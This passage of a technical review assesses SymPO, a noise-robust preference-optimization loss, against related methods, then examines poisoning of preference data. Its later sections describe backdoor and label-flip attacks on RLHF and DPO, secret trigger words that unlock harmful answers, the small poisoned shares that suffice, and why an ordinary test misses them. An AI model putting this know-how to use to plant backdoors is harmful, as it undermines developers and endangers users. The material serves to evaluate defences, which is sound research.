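None of the preprint's training runs used asymmetric noise, although it presents its handling of this noise as a main advance over ROPO and rDPO. Its only asymmetric example plots the risk on simulated pairs before and after swapping their order. The journal version's abstract describes tests on a synthetic dataset and on language models, as the preprint's does, but does not mention tests with asymmetric noise.

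The rDPO baseline is also in doubt, because the preprint's appendix misprints both flip-rate corrections. Its cDPO formula swaps the weights of the two terms, so with no flips it would teach the policy to prefer the worse answer every time. cDPO's score of 84.3% suggests that the code used the right formula. The rDPO formula has a minus sign before its second term, ε/(1 − 2ε) × log σ(−z), where there should be a plus. This turns it into cDPO's loss multiplied by a constant. The code may contain the same error, in which case the preprint never tested rDPO. The scores can't rule this out, because cDPO and rDPO are within 1.3 points of each other in every test.

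### What the ROPO comparison leaves out

Nishimori and colleagues used only ROPO's loss, to compare losses directly. The full ROPO method also removes the 20% of pairs with the largest loss partway through training. It then generates new answers to the prompts from those pairs and adds some of them to the training data as the worse answer in a new pair. This filtering depends on the loss separating correct labels from flipped ones. In a summarization test with Llama-2-7B, flipped pairs made up 60% of the pairs with the largest ROPO loss, but only about 34% of those with the largest DPO loss.

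Liang and colleagues measured how much each part of ROPO contributes, using Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback and GPT-4 as the judge. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO won 82.7% of comparisons, ROPO's loss alone won 86.3%, and the loss with filtering won 88.1%. Adding the new answers lowered the win rate to 87.7%. Most of the gain over DPO came from the loss, but filtering added nearly two percentage points, about as much as SymPO's lead over ROPO's loss alone on UltraFeedback. A developer could combine the same filter with SymPO.

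The later conference paper, *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the method beat all its baselines under random flips and four practical kinds of noise, a broader range than in the SymPO preprint.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

SymPO applies the same loss to every pair. Several newer methods instead estimate how much to trust each label, which could let them handle noise that varies between pairs.

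Xu and colleagues call their method Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO). If p = σ(z) is the policy's probability for the recorded label and ε is the estimated flip probability for that pair, the loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

FA-DPO gives a pair with ε = 0 the same weight as DPO does, and gives a pair with ε = 0.5 no weight. Above 0.5, the update reverses direction, so the method treats the other answer as the better one. As ε approaches 0.5 from below, the weight becomes proportional to σ(z)σ(−z), the weight under the sigmoid loss. In this sense, SymPO treats every label the way FA-DPO treats a very unreliable one. But with the right ε, FA-DPO still has its optimum at the true reward gap, so it preserves the size of the gap, which SymPO discards.

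With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against the model it started from, DPO 56.1% and ROPO 50.3%. The test favors FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a formula based on features such as answer length, and FA-DPO then estimated the flips from length. Human errors may not depend on any feature the method uses. Still, ROPO's result suggests that SymPO could also do poorly, because ROPO's loss is mostly the sigmoid loss, which SymPO can also use.

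*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not need such a list of features. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct, given the current model, and training the model with those probabilities as weights. Adding it to DPO, IPO and two other preference losses raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, by up to 7.0% over the standard versions. Cao and colleagues also show that RE-PO can recover how reliable each annotator is, but only if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and each update uses all the data.

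The most recent of these methods is RW-DPO, introduced in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026). It gives each label a reliability between 0 and 1. A label at 1 counts as it does in DPO, a label at one half has no effect, and a label at 0 trains the policy toward the opposite preference. RW-DPO starts from a policy trained with DPO, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy. A penalty for lowering a label's reliability keeps any label the policy agrees with at exactly 1.

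In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, each method was compared with DPO trained on the original labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, RW-DPO's win rates were 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%, while DPO's fell from 45.9% to 34.5%. rDPO was given the true flip rate, and its win rate fell from 49.4% to 40.0%. cDPO did worse than plain DPO, as expected from its double shrinkage.

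The method did this while finding fewer than a third of the flipped labels, and it wrongly treated 11% to 13% of the others as suspect. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues proved that even someone who knew the true rewards, and thought a flip as likely as not, would have a 1/(1 + e^|d|) chance of misjudging whether a single label had been flipped, where d is the true reward gap. That chance is 10% at a gap of 2.20 and 50% when the two answers are equally good. SymPO doesn't need to identify which labels were flipped, which is an advantage on close pairs.

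Estimating reliability also helps less when the errors follow a pattern. In simulations where label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the learned preference direction was 0.57 radians from the true one for RW-DPO and 0.59 for DPO, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on the correct labels.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested SymPO, and RE-PO's abstract reports gains only over the standard losses. The closest available comparison is indirect. RW-DPO performed about as well as PLC-DPO, which also corrects labels pair by pair. Luo and colleagues report that PLC-DPO, in its own paper's tests, beat ROPO and Dr. DPO, the two methods most similar to SymPO, at every flip rate. That result would apply directly to SymPO's sigmoid version only if Dr. DPO had been run at β′ = 1.

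## Does SymPO protect against deliberate poisoning?

The risk identity behind SymPO assumes that every pair has the same flip probability. An attacker can violate that assumption with very few flips by choosing which labels to reverse, and those errors can all push the model in the same direction. A careless annotator's errors are spread across the dataset, where correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh them.

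*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes two ways of poisoning preference data. A label-flip attack reverses labels in an existing dataset, while an injection attack adds new pairs to it. SymPO's theory concerns only flipped labels.

Attackers also have different aims. Some use untargeted flipping just to make the model worse. Others try to steer training towards a particular policy. A backdoor makes the model behave badly when a trigger appears, usually a phrase in the prompt, and leaves its other answers unchanged.

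Some attacks damage a single ability without a trigger. Shi, Xie and colleagues (*SAFER*, 2026) flipped the labels on a small, selected share of the safety-related pairs used to train a reward model. The model's safety score fell substantially, but its score on ordinary chat barely changed.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Backdoor attacks require the least poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who wants a secret word to unlock harmful answers. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or about 212 conversations, cut a reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the prompt contained the word, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. On prompts without the word, accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so an ordinary test would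 not have revealed the attack.

Getting the backdoor into the language model was harder. With models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data for the backdoor to persist through both stages of RLHF.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF. Poisoning 0.5% of 42,537 preference pairs was enough to backdoor DPO, while RLHF required at least 4%. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model's answers to prompts containing the backdoor trigger at 3.42 out of 5 when the attacker had chosen the 0.5%, and 2.26 when the pairs were random.

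Attacks without a trigger took far more data. Flipping a chosen 25% of the labels did about as much damage as flipping a random 50%, the rate at which labels carry no information about which answer is safer. SymPO's guarantee covers a random flip rate of 25%, but the same number of chosen flips can be much more harmful.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% to 5% of the pairs used to train 22 models with DPO. One attack was meant to make a model mention a brand or political topic after a trigger. Averaged over four such targets, the share of answers mentioning the target rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The effect grew log-linearly with the poisoned share, and it sometimes extended to triggers absent from the training data.

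In that attack, Fu and colleagues inserted the brand or topic into the answer people already preferred and left the label unchanged. The attack therefore creates no flipped labels, which are what SymPO's loss is designed to resist.

A trigger can also be a whole topic, which is harder to spot than an odd phrase. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs taught a model to be negative about AI in response to prompts about AI. Training raised the attack's success rate, and the model still improved on the benchmark for its intended task. However, the preference it learned from the pairs carried over only partly to the answers it wrote.

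For injection attacks, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many added pairs would steer training to a chosen policy. The number proven sufficient grows in proportion to the clean dataset, for both RLHF and DPO. This doesn't show that a larger dataset is harder to poison, because a smaller attack might also work. For DPO, the number of pairs below which an attack must fail doesn't grow with the dataset. The proofs assume simple reward functions and policies, and an attacker who can write answers with whatever features the attack requires.

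### Why the guarantee does not reach a backdoor

Suppose 100 of 20,000 training pairs contain a trigger phrase, and an attacker flips all 100. The overall flip rate is only 0.5%, but among the triggered pairs it is 100%. Putting ε = 1 into the expected loss for a pair gives

(1 − 2)ℓ(z) + K = K − ℓ(z).

The multiplier is now negative, so a reward function that fits the true preferences on these pairs has a higher risk than one that reverses them. A flexible model can minimize the risk under a symmetric loss by ranking answers correctly when the phrase is absent and reversing the ranking when it is present, which is the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to flip all 100 pairs, since randomly flipping more than half of them would also make the multiplier negative.

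No loss can recover the true preference from those labels alone, because honest annotators who preferred the other answer whenever the phrase appeared would have produced the same data. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as a set of trusted labels or the knowledge that the phrase should not affect which answer is preferred.

SymPO might still slow the backdoor down. If the policy first learns the correct ranking from the other 19,900 pairs, that ranking will contradict the flipped labels, and the sigmoid loss will give them little weight. But this protection is missing at the start of training, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models learn poisoned labels faster when a fixed trigger accompanies them. None of these backdoor studies tested a symmetric loss, so the size of any slowdown is unknown.

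With the sigmoid and ramp losses, the guarantee still covers scattered flips, even deliberate ones, as long as most labels on every pair remain correct. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so an attacker who flips it leaves that pair with no correct label. The model can then recover only by generalising from similar pairs, which a trigger prevents.

Collecting more labels per pair would help. If five people label each pair and one always picks the worse answer, the better answer's expected share of the votes falls from p to 0.8p. That is still a majority when p is above 62.5%, but the attacker can reverse closer pairs. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another compare the answers. In the dataset they used, the same person did both, so an attacker could add a trigger and then mislabel the pair.

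### A test with chosen flips

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who had earlier distinguished flips from injections, published a comparison of defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. Their main policies are log-linear. A fixed network turns each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the 384 weights.

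They flipped 30% of the labels, or 48,000, in three different ways:

- Random flips fall on any pair with equal probability.
- High-impact flips fall on the pairs where reversing a label changes the training update most.
- Targeted flips steer DPO towards a chosen policy, in this case one whose weights are as far from the reference policy's as those of clean DPO, but in the opposite direction.

Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common poisoning is.

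They measured how far each trained policy was from the one DPO learns on clean data, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over 5,000 new prompts with 100 candidate answers each. Zero means the policies are identical.

| Method | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
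| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO, which received the true flip rate, was the best method under random flips and the worst under targeted ones. Its correction for random flips enlarges the reward gaps in the recorded labels, including those the attacker created.

The Dr. DPO result is the most relevant to SymPO because Yang and colleagues ran Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, where it has the same minimisers as SymPO's sigmoid loss. Under targeted flips, its policy ended up more than three times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO's did. They point out that Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels the policy already fits. Once the attacker's labels have shaped the policy, it fits the correct labels poorly, so they get less weight.

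In weight space, the attacker's target was 40.3 away from the clean policy. DPO ended 30.7 away, while rDPO and Dr. DPO ended between 54 and 58 away, farther than the target.

With random flips, Dr. DPO's distance was 0.082, twice DPO's, which is more surprising. Without flips, Dr. DPO learned almost the same policy as DPO. Random flips don't change which policy minimises a symmetric loss, so its distance should have stayed near zero with enough data and training. Sampling error could explain the larger distance, because flips make good and bad policies harder to tell apart. Training could also have been incomplete, or it could have stopped at a poor local minimum, because the sigmoid loss isn't convex. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

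WDPO and KLDPO, which are designed for shifts in the mix of preference data, did best of the five against targeted flips. The trade-off for this stability was that they ended up about 0.09 to 0.10 away from DPO even when no label was wrong.

This evidence about SymPO is indirect because Yang and colleagues did not test it by name. Dr. DPO's logarithm changes the size of its training steps, and the ramp loss could behave differently from the sigmoid. A policy with 384 trainable weights is also far less flexible than a language model. The researchers' small experiment with nonlinear policies did not include Dr. DPO.

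The measure also doesn't capture answer quality, since a policy can move away from DPO's without giving worse answers. Because it averages over ordinary prompts, a backdoor would barely change it. Still, the measurements make it hard to argue that a symmetric loss protects against deliberately chosen flips in general.

### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called trimming, which removes the K pairs whose contributions to the DPO gradient would change most if their labels were flipped. K is the most labels the developer thinks an attacker could have flipped. In a log-linear policy, the size of this change in gradient doesn't depend on what the policy has learned so far or on whether someone has already flipped the label, so a developer can calculate it before training and doesn't try to identify the flipped labels. A softer version keeps the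 K pairs but gives them less weight.

Their bound on the gradient error has two parts. The first is the bias from discarding pairs, which is present even if every label is correct. The second is the effect of any flips that aren't discarded, which is at most K times the largest possible change among the remaining pairs, divided by the number of remaining pairs. If training keeps the weights within a limited region, the gradient bound also limits how far the final policy can drift from clean DPO, however long training lasts.

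Unlike SymPO's guarantee, this one holds for any set of up to K flips, even if they are chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. But the limit can be loose, and it doesn't imply that trimming beats plain DPO. The next table uses the same measure as before. The penalty grows as the policy's weights move away from the reference policy's.

| Method | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
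| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trimming works very well against high-impact flips because it removes all of them. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Against targeted flips, trimming is worse than no defence. It removes only 42% of the flipped pairs and discards many correctly labelled ones.

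Adding the penalty to trimming cuts the targeted distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone cuts it to 0.130. The target mirrors the clean policy across the reference policy, where training started, so the reference policy's weights must be half of 40.3, or about 20.2, from the clean policy's. Trimming with the penalty ended 21.2 away, so by that measure the defended policy was no closer to the clean one than it had been before training.

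The developer also has to guess K. When no labels were flipped but K was set to 48,000, trimming moved the policy 0.018 away from clean DPO and soft trimming moved it 0.007. In smaller tests on three datasets, trimming with the penalty beat DPO when targeted flips made up 20% or 30% of the labels. At 5%, which is closer to the share in the backdoor studies, DPO without a defence stayed closer to the clean policy than every version with the penalty.

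A developer could trim a dataset and then train on it with SymPO, but only part of the proof would carry over. Under the sigmoid loss, the effect of a flip depends on the current margin but is at most half as large as under DPO, so the limit on surviving flips would still hold. The step from gradients to policies would not carry over, because it relies on the convexity of the logistic loss, and the sigmoid loss isn't convex.
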